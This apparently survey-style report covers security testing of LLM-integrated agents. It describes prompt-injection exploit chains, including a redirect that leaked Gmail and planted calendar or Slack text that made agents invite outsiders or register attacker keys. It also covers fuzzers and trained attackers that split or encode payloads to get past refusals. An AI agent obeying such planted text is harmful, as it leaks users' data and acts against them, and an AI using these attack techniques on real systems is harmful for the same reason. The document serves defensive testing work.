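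A judge is still needed when the harm is in the wording of an answer, such as a misleading summary of a contract. In other cases, the team can use the state check to determine the result and a judge to pick out runs for a person to read.

### Chains that professional testers found

The most serious findings in professional tests often combine a model weakness with ordinary web features or flaws. In one of Trail of Bits' attacks on Comet, the user asked the assistant to summarise a page. The page presented its text as three fragments, which the assistant had to fetch and then combine at another address. The attacker's server redirected the first fragment to Gmail, where the user was already logged in. The assistant treated the user's mail as part of the article and put it into the address of the combining page, which sent it to the attacker.

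The assistant followed a redirect with the user's login and then sent what it had read to another site, so the attacker didn't have to break into Gmail. For the mail assistant, this suggests that a link to a harmless page may lead somewhere else once the assistant opens it, a hypothesis the table of pairs doesn't state explicitly.

In the test that ended with access to an administrator's account, Quarkslab first used Spikee, a tool for testing LLM applications, to send the product a ready-made set of prompts. This was easy because the product didn't limit how many prompts one user could send. The generic scan provided the first clue, the repeated image, but would not have found the exposed cookie or the missing ownership check.

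Nastaj found a different kind of error at a logistics company, where certain special characters in a chat message caused the server to return an error containing internal settings. Nastaj then found other customers' identifiers in the website's JavaScript and repeated the request with one of them. This time, the error included a secret key for a Copilot service. The leak did not involve the model's answers, so a judge that read only those answers would have missed it.

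### Testing a fix

Suppose the team finds that a meeting invitation can make the morning briefing display an image that carries private text to an outside server. The developers then exclude outsiders' invitations from the briefing, which stops the original attack.

The team now has to try other routes to the same operation. An attacker could send an email asking the assistant to add an event with the planted text in its title. The next briefing would load it as one of the user's own events, and the image would appear again. Adding an event can therefore turn an email into a trusted source, though it looked like a nuisance in the original plan. A better fix is to stop the interface from loading outside images, whatever the model writes. The team would then check links and every other way of writing an image, since EchoLeak got past a filter that missed one notation.

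*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of challenge into a system that writes protections automatically. One model drafts a set of rules for the agent and a program that checks its tool calls. A separate reviewer, which never sees the test tasks, looks for the easiest way around each rule: renaming a file, moving it, rephrasing the instruction or using a different tool that does the same thing. If a draft passes, the system tests it on both attacks and ordinary tasks and uses the failures to guide the next draft.

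Each protection's score is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed minus the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Without the reviewer, the protections scored as well or better on the tasks used to develop them, but an average of 19.5 points worse on new tasks. One protection guarded personal data only when the agent used one of two tools, identified by name, so any other tool with the same function would have bypassed it.

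Order and timing can matter too. One finance rule stopped an agent from selling assets and then paying an outside account, but allowed the payment if it came first. A telecom rule limited how many changes an agent could make, but counted each change only after it finished, so an agent could get past the limit by making many at once. The mail assistant would have the same problem if its harness counted outgoing emails only after sending them.

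A fix also has to leave the product useful. An assistant that refuses every request is safe from most attacks but useless, and in HarnessSecurity-Bench, cutting off the network stopped legitimate work along with the attacks. After a fix, the team should rerun its benign controls and add harmless tasks that resemble the attack, such as a genuine request to forward mail to an accountant.

The team should run the same attacks before and after the fix and compare the results attack by attack. McNemar's test uses only the attacks whose outcome changed. Let $b$ be the number that the fix stopped and $c$ the number that newly succeeded. If the fix had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, $b$ was 7 and $c$ was 0, which gives a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^7 = 0.016$. With $b = 5$ and $c = 0$, the p-value would be 0.06, so a small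 test can miss a real improvement. Li and colleagues also had only 30 ordinary tasks for each combination of model and domain, too few to distinguish a modest loss of usefulness from chance.

### Fitting protections to the domain

Li and colleagues ran their system separately for five models in three domains: file management, finance and telecom customer service. They compared the results with three existing defences, which they left unchanged throughout. The figures are averages over all 15 combinations of model and domain. In a direct attack, the user makes the harmful request.

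| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 50.9% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 69.7% | 44.3% | 31.1% |
| DRIFT | 77.1% | 49.3% | 35.2% |
| Progent | 56.4% | 14.7% | 6.3% |
| EvoSafeHarness | 79.8% | 12.6% | 7.4% |

Progent stopped about as many attacks as EvoSafeHarness but blocked much more ordinary work. The comparison favours EvoSafeHarness because it was tuned on tasks from each domain, while the other defences were not tuned. Part of its advantage may therefore come from tuning in general rather than from being matched to a domain.

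The protections are better evidence that the domain matters. For all five models, the finance version kept a record of past trades, because individually permitted trades can add up to market manipulation. Every telecom version checked that a request concerned the caller's own account, and every file-management version checked what kind of action the agent was about to take. Each of these mechanisms appeared only in its own domain. CaMeL didn't reduce the average success of attacks in telecom, where the harmful actions used ordinary customer-service tools.

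Some protection carries over. Li and colleagues took the version they developed on AgentDojo and ran it unchanged on AgentDyn, which has different tools and tasks. No attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 75.0% of their tasks, compared with 73.3% without protection. Both benchmarks test only indirect attacks, where a harness in any domain can often compare an action with the user's request. That comparison helps much less when the user is the attacker, because the harness then needs information about which requests the business should refuse.

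The system held up fairly well when an attacker could revise the attack texts. The attack success rate rose from 10.7% with the original texts to 17.9% after up to 16 revisions. These percentages match three and five successes in 28 tasks. If that was the sample, the Wilson interval for the final rate runs from about 8% to 36%.

The protections made no difference to a few kinds of harm. In finance, messages meant to scam a client succeeded in 9 of 15 cases with and without them. The agent was supposed to email that client, so the recipient and the tool were correct and only the content was harmful. The mail assistant would have the same weakness. A rule that limits it to recipients the user has named would stop it from forwarding an invoice to a stranger, but not from sending a real customer the wrong bank details.

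## How can testing be automated across many applications?

Testing the hypothetical mail assistant required an inventory, a plan of 1,158 runs and a working copy of the product. A company with fifty such assistants can't repeat that work by hand for each one, but it can reuse the method of finding attacks. A program can identify what each application can do, work out which attacks would make sense there, and write new attack texts for it. Copying attack texts from one assistant to another would save little work, because many of them won't transfer.

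AART (2023) had a language model write test prompts for a new application from a description of its policies, uses and users. RedAgent (2024) adjusted its attacks to each chatbot's replies and stored strategies that had worked. Both of these early systems mainly tested whether a model would produce harmful text, so neither had to follow an attack through an application's tools to its effect. Newer systems do follow attacks that far, and their methods depend mostly on whether the tester has the application's source code.

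### Tracing model output through the code

A tester with the source code can use taint analysis. The tester treats some input as untrusted, or tainted, and follows it through the program to see whether it reaches a dangerous function without being checked. In an LLM-integrated application, the path to that function goes through the model's output.

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw of this kind in a popular open-source agent, which its developers have since patched. One of the agent's search tools checked its input for a certain label and passed any text after the label to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. An attacker could therefore ask the agent for a document search and include the label followed by code. The model chose the search tool because the request sounded like a search, and the tool ran the code on the server.

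The first systematic attempt to find code-execution flaws in these applications was LLMSmith, introduced in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (2023). It maps which functions in a program call which others and reports any route from a function users can reach to a dangerous one. It then tries ready-made prompts to confirm the flaw. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu credit LLMSmith with finding 19 such flaws across 11 frameworks and tools, which led to 13 entries in the CVE catalogue.

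The map of function calls is unreliable, because Python programs often decide which function to call only while running. When Liu and colleagues ran LLMSmith on 20 open-source agents, 332 of its 342 reports were false. Some were about functions whose input no user could influence, and others about functions with checks that LLMSmith didn't detect. It also missed 25 of the 35 known flaws in these agents, 16 of them because it searched for only three dangerous functions. Searching for more functions would catch those 16, but would probably also produce more false reports.

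AgentFuzz, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, avoids false reports by triggering each flaw before reporting it. It is a fuzzer, a program that feeds many varied inputs to another program and watches for faults. It works in four steps:

1. AgentFuzz finds the chains of function calls that end in a dangerous function. Developers usually name functions after what they do, so a language model can read the names along a chain and write a request likely to set it off.
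2. It sends the request to the agent and scores the result. The score depends on how close the program came to the dangerous function and how well the request matched the purpose of the tool that contains it.
3. It revises the most promising requests. If the agent chose the wrong tool, AgentFuzz changes what the request asks for. If the right tool ran but stopped at a condition in the code, such as the missing label, AgentFuzz works out what text would satisfy the condition and adds it.
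4. Once a request reaches the dangerous function, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless piece of code and checks that the function receives it.

AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 14 of the same 20 agents and made no false reports. The researchers then replaced the harmless code with harmful code by hand and exploited all 34. In 14 cases they had to add text to get past the model's refusals or the developer's prompt, and in five they had to escape a restricted environment. AgentFuzz took about three and a half hours of processor time per agent, and at most $7 in model fees.

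AgentFuzz also tested generic attack prompts by replacing its application-specific requests with standard prompts from LLMSmith and other scanners. It could still revise these prompts, but it found only 19 flaws in the same amount of time.

Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of the known flaws, but nearly all of those flaws were known because AgentFuzz had found them. A better estimate comes from their check of 83 dangerous function calls, chosen at random from the roughly 794 that AgentFuzz had not reported. One of the 83 was vulnerable, so AgentFuzz may have missed around ten flaws and found about three-quarters of the total. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on one vulnerable call, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2 missed flaws to about 50.

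The same approach works for other kinds of harm. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* describes AgentDoS, a fuzzer that looks for requests that make an agent use excessive resources. It found 36 flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents.

### Using tool calls as feedback

In the flaw that AgentFuzz missed in that sample, the agent, Devika, stored the attacker's text and passed it to a dangerous function only while handling a later message. Flaws like this are easy to miss because no single step looks wrong. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Together, these steps let whoever wrote the web page run code on the user's machine.

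*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for these tool sequences by working backwards. It first finds tools whose input can reach a dangerous function, then looks for other tools that could supply that input, either directly or through a saved file or database record. A language model discards sequences that no realistic task would need.

ChainFuzzer then has to get the agent to follow the sequence, which is difficult because the model decides which tools to call. It writes a request, runs the agent and compares the tools the agent used with the intended sequence. If the agent skipped a step or passed on the wrong file name, ChainFuzzer rewrites that part of the request. It accepts the request once the agent has followed the whole sequence five times in a row. In a sample of 200 sequences, the agent completed the sequence in 27% of runs with the original request and 95% with the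 repaired one.

Finally, ChainFuzzer adds a payload, either in the user's message or in material the agent will read. If the model refuses, ChainFuzzer splits, encodes or reformats the payload and tries again. Wu and colleagues ran it on 20 popular open-source agents and frameworks, all using GPT-5.1. In 68 hours it confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of them, and 302 of these flaws needed more than one tool. A version that couldn't build sequences of tools found only the 63 that needed just one.

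The researchers checked the 200 sampled sequences by hand and found that 183 were correct at every step. This check covered only the candidate sequences, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate for the 365 flaws.

I would treat the total with some caution. In 225 of the 365 cases, the payload came from the agent's own user, and whether that is a vulnerability depends on what the user was already allowed to do. Someone who gets a coding agent to run a command on their own laptop has gained nothing, but a stranger who does the same through a public website may have taken over a server. For the third of the flaws that involve running system commands, ChainFuzzer counts a success when text influenced by the payload reaches the function that runs commands, even though shell tools are designed to pass text to that function.

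AgentFuzz found 34 flaws in 20 agents, and ChainFuzzer also tested 13 of them. The choice of targets therefore explains little of the tenfold difference in their counts. ChainFuzzer searches for longer attacks, and the two studies probably also differ in what they count as a flaw.

Tool calls can also guide a search that doesn't analyse the code. Ordinary fuzzers keep an input if it makes the program execute code that earlier inputs didn't reach. *VeriGrey* (2026) explains that this works poorly for agents because the model chooses which tool to use, so an agent can behave in a new way without executing any new code. VeriGrey therefore uses the sequence of tool calls to guide its search. Agents also reject text garbled by random changes, so VeriGrey rewrites its attacks in ways that keep them readable.

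*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026) reran VeriGrey against agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AgentDojo, VeriGrey achieved the attacker's goal in 67.8% of cases, compared with 49.6% for a simpler method without access to the tool calls, also taken from the VeriGrey study. VeriGrey almost never succeeded against the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, reward partial progress more directly. Their tool, TrajRed, measures how far the agent got along a known harmful sequence of tool calls, so it can distinguish an attack that failed at the last step from one that the model ignored. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, TrajRed succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best rival automated method. But the tester has to supply the harmful sequence, so TrajRed can only improve attacks on weaknesses that somebody has already thought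 of.

### Searching without the source code

ASPIRE, which comes from researchers at Google and Michigan State University, tries to discover the weaknesses as well. It doesn't need the source code, but it does need descriptions of the tools and a test copy in which it can plant text, choose the user's request and read the record of tool calls. It is therefore a tool for a developer or a hired tester, and its results don't show what a stranger could do. It automates most of the manual procedure for testing one application:

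1. ASPIRE reads the descriptions of the agent and its tools. It lists the places where a stranger could plant text, the tools that read those places and the tools that could do harm.
2. It joins these into a "behaviour graph", a map of possible routes from planted text to harm. A typical route starts in a calendar, passes through the tool that reads it and the model's planning, and ends with an action such as sending an email.
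3. Two language models, which the paper calls experts, decide what to test. The explore expert looks for new harms and untested routes. The exploit expert repeats attacks that worked, tries to complete those that nearly did, and tests whether they work with other sources and methods. Each expert proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds, so one run has at most 128 tests.
4. Each proposal names only a harm, a method and a place to plant the text. Another model turns it into a test by writing the planted text and an innocent user request that should lead the agent to read it.
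5. ASPIRE runs the test. Fixed rules check whether the harmful action took place, and a language model works out where a failed attack stopped. ASPIRE confirms a vulnerability only if the rules are satisfied and the record links the planted text to the harm.
6. The results update the graph for the next round. ASPIRE also stores lessons about how to search, such as when to give up on a source, and uses them in later runs on other agents.

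The graph records the results for each part of a route separately. In one example from the paper, the agent read a planted calendar entry in all four tests and sent the attacker's email in two. A confirmation step blocked another route, and ASPIRE had not yet tested whether the entry could reach the agent's long-term memory. A developer can therefore see which part of a route a defence has blocked, which an overall success rate would not show.

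He, Mitra and colleagues tested ASPIRE on the simulated applications in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, mostly with Gemini 3.7 Flash running the agent. ASPIRE's attack success rate, measured here as the share of its own tests that caused the intended harm, reached 54.1% on AgentDojo and 44.6% on AgentDyn. The three rival methods never exceeded 0.7%. They were an AI attacker with no fixed method, the general search method from *AGENTVIGIL* (by Wang, Siu and colleagues), and VeriGrey.

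The comparison favors ASPIRE. The rival methods had to use the benchmarks' user requests and attacker goals and could change only the planted text, while ASPIRE also chose the goal, the source and the user's request. Choosing the request is a large advantage. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to review their schedule and handle any follow-ups. This tells the agent to act on whatever it finds in the calendar, which makes a planted entry much more likely to work. Developers should still test such requests, because real users make them.

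ASPIRE also chose which tests to run, and its exploit expert deliberately returned to weaknesses that earlier tests had exploited. The 54.1% is therefore not the chance that a typical attack on the agent succeeds.

He, Mitra and colleagues conclude that optimising attack texts for fixed tasks is no longer sufficient against recent models. That may be true of the three competing methods they tested, but the trained attacker from "Climbing the Hill" had some success against every recent model it was tried on, using AgentDyn's own tasks.

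The variety of ASPIRE's findings is more useful to a developer than its success rate. ASPIRE found up to 96 distinct vulnerabilities, each a different combination of harm, method and source. In one, text in the title of an otherwise empty Slack channel got the agent to invite outsiders to the workspace. Many human testers would not have thought of a channel title as a source. In another, an agent working on GitHub registered the attacker's access key, because the planted text presented it as part of an automated deployment. The attacker could then change the code in all the user's private projects.

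The paper describes ASPIRE's coverage as nearly complete, but this is true only of the routes by which an attack can enter. Its successful attacks used all 27 places where text could be planted and 60 of the 61 tools that read them. They used only 52 of the 90 tools that change something, including 27 of the 63 in AgentDyn, where many actions require several earlier steps. The remaining 38 tools may be safe, or ASPIRE may not have found a way to reach them.

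The researchers also removed parts of ASPIRE to see how much each contributed. With the explore expert alone, it found 81 distinct vulnerabilities and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 40.0%. With the exploit expert alone, it found 24 and had an ASR of 45.5%. With both, it found 96 and had an ASR of 52.4%. The lessons stored from earlier runs raised the ASR by about seven percentage points on average.

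Without the behaviour graph, no attack succeeded in any of the seven simulated applications. This result is hard to interpret because the graph contains both the results of earlier tests and the initial map of the application, including the agent's sources and tools, which any tester would want to know at a minimum. Repeating the tests with the initial map but no updates would show what the rest of the graph contributes.

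ASPIRE gives fairly good evidence that a search method can transfer between applications. The same program found vulnerabilities in banking, travel, shopping and four other areas, in two harness designs, and with a second model running the agent. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as both the attacker and the agent's model, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 32.6% in daily-life tasks to 75.3% in banking. When three defences were tested one at a time, ASPIRE's ASR on AgentDojo fell from 52.4% to between 42.0% and 51.0%.

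### Finding text that somebody has already planted

ASPIRE plants the text itself, so the text's location is known. But an outsider may already have planted instructions in the years of old emails and documents that a company's agent reads, and the company wouldn't know where. *PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such text by varying the user's requests.

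PI-Hunter first lists the sources the agent can read. For each one, it writes ordinary requests that encourage the agent to fetch and quote a lot of material. A language model examines the record of each run for signs of planted instructions, and PI-Hunter revises the requests accordingly. It might ask for a wider range of dates or pose as a new employee who needs the history of a project.

When PI-Hunter finds planted text, it reports both the source and the tool that loaded it. A developer needs both because an agent may have several tools that read the same source, and the fault may lie in only one of them. PI-Hunter then temporarily blocks the text, the source or the tool so that later requests don't keep finding the same easy-to-find text.

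PI-Hunter was tested with three models on five kinds of attack text planted in AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In these 30 settings, it found between 60% and 92% of the compromised sources. An AI tester with no fixed method found fewer in every setting. For example, with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest attack texts on AgentDojo, PI-Hunter found 83% and the other tester found 26%.

PI-Hunter also makes false reports. Between 56% and 92% of the sources it named were compromised, so in the worst setting almost half of its reports named a clean source. It also did much worse with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Against the strongest attack texts on AgentDojo, it found 48% of the compromised sources, and 30% when the agent had a filter called PIGuard. A filter that keeps planted text from the agent also hides it from PI-Hunter, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the filter made the agent less safe.

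### Training a model to attack

ASPIRE and PI-Hunter use ordinary language models with detailed instructions. OpenAI instead trained a model specifically to attack (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). The training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its recent production models.

A model can learn to attack many kinds of application only if it has many to practise on. To train GPT-Red, OpenAI converted tasks that it already used to teach its models ordinary skills, such as browsing the web, reading email and calendars, calling developers' own functions and writing code. In a typical task, the program pauses just before the agent reads the result of a tool call, and GPT-Red rewrites one part of that result, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red can try drafts on the agent and revise them after seeing how the agent responds.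 Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't control.

GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack succeeds, and the defending model earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Both models learn at the same time, so as the defending model learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another.

In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a few similar strategies, as RL-Hammer and PISmith had. Adding defenders with different weaknesses reduced this problem. OpenAI also trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models and tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many didn't work on the other models, which suggests that GPT-Red had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model.

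GPT-Red did well on tasks outside its training. In scenarios from the public competition where people tried to hijack 13 models, it broke GPT-5.1 more often than the human participants or GPT-5.5 did. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try. In a separate test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

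The most relevant test for automation targeted a real product, a vending machine that Andon Labs runs in OpenAI's office. Its AI agent talks to customers on Slack, orders stock and sets prices. GPT-Red, a trained attacker, received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack used invented metadata to make its message appear to come from an administrator. This shows that a trained attacker can succeed in an unfamiliar application, but the test covered only one application, and somebody had to build the simulation first.

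OpenAI also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on that model succeeded. This training doesn't fix flaws in a product's permissions or display code.

Few companies can afford a training run on this scale. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin et al., 2026) presents a cheaper alternative called PIMiner, one of the attackers that AutoPI's developers used for comparison. PIMiner leaves the attacking model unchanged and stores what it learns in text files. Each file describes a strategy, the targets and tasks it suits, and when it fails. For a new case, PIMiner selects the most relevant files and makes about ten attempts.

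On 30 test cases from AgentDojo, PIMiner succeeded 86.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The sample is small, but the approach has the practical advantage that a tester can read the files, correct them and use them on a new model without any training.

### The work that remains for each application

All of these systems reduce the work of thinking up and writing attacks, but someone still has to separately provide the other things they need for each application.

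| System | What the tester must provide | What the researchers tested | How it decides that an attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | Source code, with monitoring added by hand | 20 real open-source agents | A harmless payload reaches a dangerous function |
| ChainFuzzer | Source code of the tools | 20 real open-source agents and frameworks | A payload reaches a dangerous function and, for some kinds of flaw, has a visible effect |
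| ASPIRE | Tool descriptions and a test environment | Seven simulated applications | Fixed rules, with a language model to interpret the record |
| PI-Hunter | Tool descriptions and an environment to search | Simulated applications from the same two benchmarks | A language model looks for planted instructions in the record |
| GPT-Red | A target to practise on and a place to put the text | Mostly simulated tasks, and one real vending machine | Programmed checks and language models as judges |

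Building the test copy probably takes the most work. ASPIRE and PI-Hunter could use the existing AgentDojo and AgentDyn environments, but a company would have to build a copy of its own product and a way to reset it after each test. A rough copy might give wrong test results, as Xie and colleagues' rebuilt coding products did, and one that doesn't display answers in a browser won't reveal a leak like EchoLeak.

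This makes evidence from real products especially valuable. Most of it comes from the tools that read source code. These tools can run the actual program, and CVE entries confirm many of the flaws they found. The vending machine is the only real product in these results that was tested without source code.

Second, automated testing needs a reliable oracle. AgentFuzz made no false reports because its oracle applies a simple rule that an outsider's code should never reach `eval`, whatever the application is for. Few other harms are so clear. A mail tool is supposed to send email, so whether a particular email is an attack depends on what the user wanted. AgentFuzz would therefore report nothing if planted text got the mail assistant to forward an invoice to a stranger.

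Searching by dangerous function also misses flaws in the interface. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied 21 published security advisories for open-source applications built around language models, and five concerned cross-site scripting. ChainFuzzer's list of dangerous functions doesn't cover cross-site scripting.

ASPIRE can test for a much wider range of harms, but it relies on a model to define them. When its explore expert proposes a new kind of harm, it also states what change would count as success. That definition could easily include a change the user would have been happy with, especially after an open-ended request. A person should read these definitions before trusting the number of vulnerabilities ASPIRE reports.

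Duplicate findings inflate that number too. ASPIRE's 96 vulnerabilities involve 43 different harms, because the same harm counts again if the text is in a different place or uses a different method. ChainFuzzer reported 365 flaws but identified only 199 tools that contained a reachable dangerous function, so many of the flaws must end in the same tool as another flaw. Repairing one tool might fix several flaws. Grouping the findings by the change that would stop them would help a developer plan repairs.

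Finally, somebody has to check the reports. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced possible flaws through 75 open-source projects, and developers confirmed seven and fixed five. If checking one report takes 15 minutes, checking LLMSmith's 342 reports would take more than 85 hours and yield ten real flaws.

He, Mitra and colleagues put ASPIRE's cost at between $0.23 and $2.00 per vulnerability, but this covers only the fees for using the models. At $2.00 each, 96 vulnerabilities would cost $192. Again assuming that each takes 15 minutes to check, and that a security engineer costs $100 an hour, checking them would cost another $2,400, not including repairs.

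## Who should test, and when must tests be repeated?

Five groups can test an LLM-integrated application, but none can see every step in its exploit chains. The table divides the work by what each group can see and change.

| Who | What they can test | What they can't see | What they should pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model follows planted text | The tools, permissions and display code in other companies' products | Results for each surface and number of attempts, and notice of model changes |
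| Framework or protocol maintainer | The shared code and its default settings | How each product uses the code, and with what data | Affected versions, fixes and instructions for safe use |
| Application builder | The whole chain, in a test copy | How the developer trained the model, and each customer's data and settings | Which protections customers must turn on, and what the tests left out |
| Deploying organisation | Its own connectors, permissions and approval settings | Usually the system prompt and source code | Unexpected actions, with the settings at the time |
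| Outside researcher | The public product, from an attacker's position | Internal code and logs | Steps to reproduce the attack, settings and success rate |

The builder has to do most of the testing, because only the builder can run the model, harness, tools and display together and inspect the result. But customers choose many of the settings. Nearly half the protections that Zhu and colleagues confirmed in coding harnesses are off by default, so a customer may run a configuration the builder never tested.

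A deploying organisation can find some flaws without writing any attacks. If it controls the assistant's search index, it can query the index directly with different employees' credentials and check that each person gets only documents they are allowed to open. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide, recommends this check and counts a forbidden document in the results as a failure, even if the model does not use it.

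### What makes an old result out of date

A test result applies only to the configuration that was tested. Any change that affects one of the five steps of an attack, from reading the planted text to getting the effect out, can invalidate an earlier pass.

| Change | Steps it can affect | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Whether the model obeys | Every open path, with newly written attacks |
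| New system prompt | Whether the model obeys | Every open path, starting with attacks that once worked |
| New tool or connector | All five | Every new pair of source and sink, and a sample of the old ones |
| Wider permissions or fewer approval requests | What the tool accepts and the harness authorises | Every path to that tool, including attacks that the harness used to block |
| New rendering feature or allowed domain | Whether data gets out | Every place where the interface displays model output |

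Adding one connector can create a lot of testing work. The hypothetical mail assistant had four sources and five sinks, which made 20 pairs. Connecting it to Slack would add a source, because other people write messages there, and a sink, because the assistant could post. With five sources and six sinks, the number of pairs would rise to 30. The connector would also add tool descriptions to the prompt, which could change how the model responds to attacks on the original 20 pairs.

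An application can be affected by changes its builder didn't make. A provider may update a model without changing its name, or the developer of a connected tool may rewrite its description. A service on an allowed domain may start fetching outside addresses, which would create a new relay for stolen data. The builder can detect some of these changes by storing the model version, prompt, tool descriptions, permissions and allowed domains with every test result, and marking the result out of date when any of them changes. This won't detect a new relay, so some tests also need a fixed date for repeating them.

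### A schedule with three levels

**At every change**, the builder should run a short set of regression tests, most of which don't need a real model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes tests in which a script replaces the model and returns prepared replies. For the mail assistant, the script could request a forbidden forwarding rule, and the test would pass if the harness refused. The builder can also send hostile Markdown straight to the interface and check that the browser makes no outside request. These tests are quick and give the same result each time.

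Joshi expressed 30 design decisions for a harness as 83 testable rules, then assessed Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, with a 30-item checklist based on them. Crewroom met 11 items and failed 14, and 5 went untested. One of the failed items required hiding stored credentials from every tool. One developer's assessment of one product can't show how common such failures are elsewhere, but it found faults without anyone inventing a clever prompt.

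The regression set should also include some attacks that once worked, run against the real model. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) proposes automated injection tests of this kind when developers build the software. Running twenty saved attacks ten times each would take 200 runs. If a change raised one attack's success rate from zero to 20%, ten runs would have an 89% chance of at least one success, but they would often miss a smaller rise.

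Saved attacks are least useful after a change of model, because a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones. A builder should therefore treat a new model as a major release, even if the application's code hasn't changed.

An automated attacker should search the affected paths for vulnerabilities at every release and whenever the builder adds a connector or widens a permission. It should revise attempts that fail. Its budget and list of techniques should stay the same between releases, so that a lower success rate isn't just the result of a weaker attack. The builder can add new techniques as a separate set.

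People with experience of breaking software should test a high-risk sink before it goes live. High-risk sinks include tools that run code, move money, change who has access, or create a rule that keeps acting after the conversation ends. These testers should return whenever the tool's approval rules change, and at least once a year. No experiment shows that a year is better than six months or two years, but some limit is necessary because things outside the builder's control also change.

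*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reported that human panels were far better than automated attackers at finding attacks spread over several messages. GPT-Red has since beaten human participants in some scenarios, but people are still valuable for noticing flaws that nobody told the attacker to look for, such as the missing ownership check in Quarkslab's test. A builder who can't afford an expert test of a dangerous tool can leave the tool out or require a person to approve each use.

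### What OWASP and NIST ask of testers

OWASP AI Exchange gives the most specific advice. It recommends that testers tailor their attacks to any system that goes beyond a standard chatbot. They should send the attacks through the application, so that its filters apply, and use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live product. The guide also recommends checking tool permissions without the model, reporting success rates instead of a single pass or fail, and listing untested threats as findings. Testers should retest after every fix and rerun the tests regularly, at least before deployment.

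OWASP also released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP still lists the guide as an "incubator project".

For the 2026 edition of its better-known Top 10 for LLM Applications, OWASP (2026) compared experts' rankings with thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection is first for the third year in a row, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that the number of recorded incidents is fairly low. "Excessive agency", which covers tools with more power than they need, is third.

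The order of the OWASP list is a poor guide to how one team should spend its testing budget. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "improper output handling" tenth, but that weakness let Quarkslab run a script in other users' browsers. It may deserve the most attention in a product that displays model output as HTML. The list is more useful for spotting a kind of risk that the team has forgotten.

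NIST's AI standards centre, CAISI, has published advice and experiments but no testing rules for applications. It recommends that organisations keep improving and expanding shared evaluation frameworks and adapt tests to each new system. In January, NIST (2026) published the centre's request for information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. The request didn't require developers to do anything.

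None of these documents is binding on its own, though a customer could write any of them into a contract. Legal duties to report incidents are starting to appear, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an example. Reporting harm after it happens is a different duty from testing the application beforehand.

### Two vendors' rules for outside reports

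In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. A bug bounty also pays the researcher. The vendor or another authorised body may give the flaw a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same identifier.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no vulnerability disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Of the policies that did mention them, 71% included prompt injection in their scope and 27% included jailbreaking. The vendors that accepted reports but didn't mention AI typically made generative AI applications, and this group most needs reports about tools and interfaces.

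GitHub and OpenAI both have detailed rules, but they differ on which reports qualify. GitHub pays only if the researcher demonstrates a concrete effect, such as Copilot exposing another repository's data or acting without a required confirmation. Showing that untrusted text can influence Copilot is not enough. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts attacks in which planted text hijacks another person's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time.

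Here is how the published rules would probably apply to five invented findings:

| Finding | GitHub Copilot | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text changes the wording of an answer and nothing else | Ineligible | Ineligible |
| Planted text leaks private data in 80% of attempts | Eligible if the data comes from another repository or customer | Eligible |
| The same leak works in 20% of attempts | Eligible, because GitHub publishes no minimum rate | Ineligible |
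| An issue's title makes a coding agent write harmful code in its own repository, which a person then has to review | Ineligible | Possibly eligible, if the harm is material |
| A user gets the model to break its own content rules | Ineligible | Ineligible |

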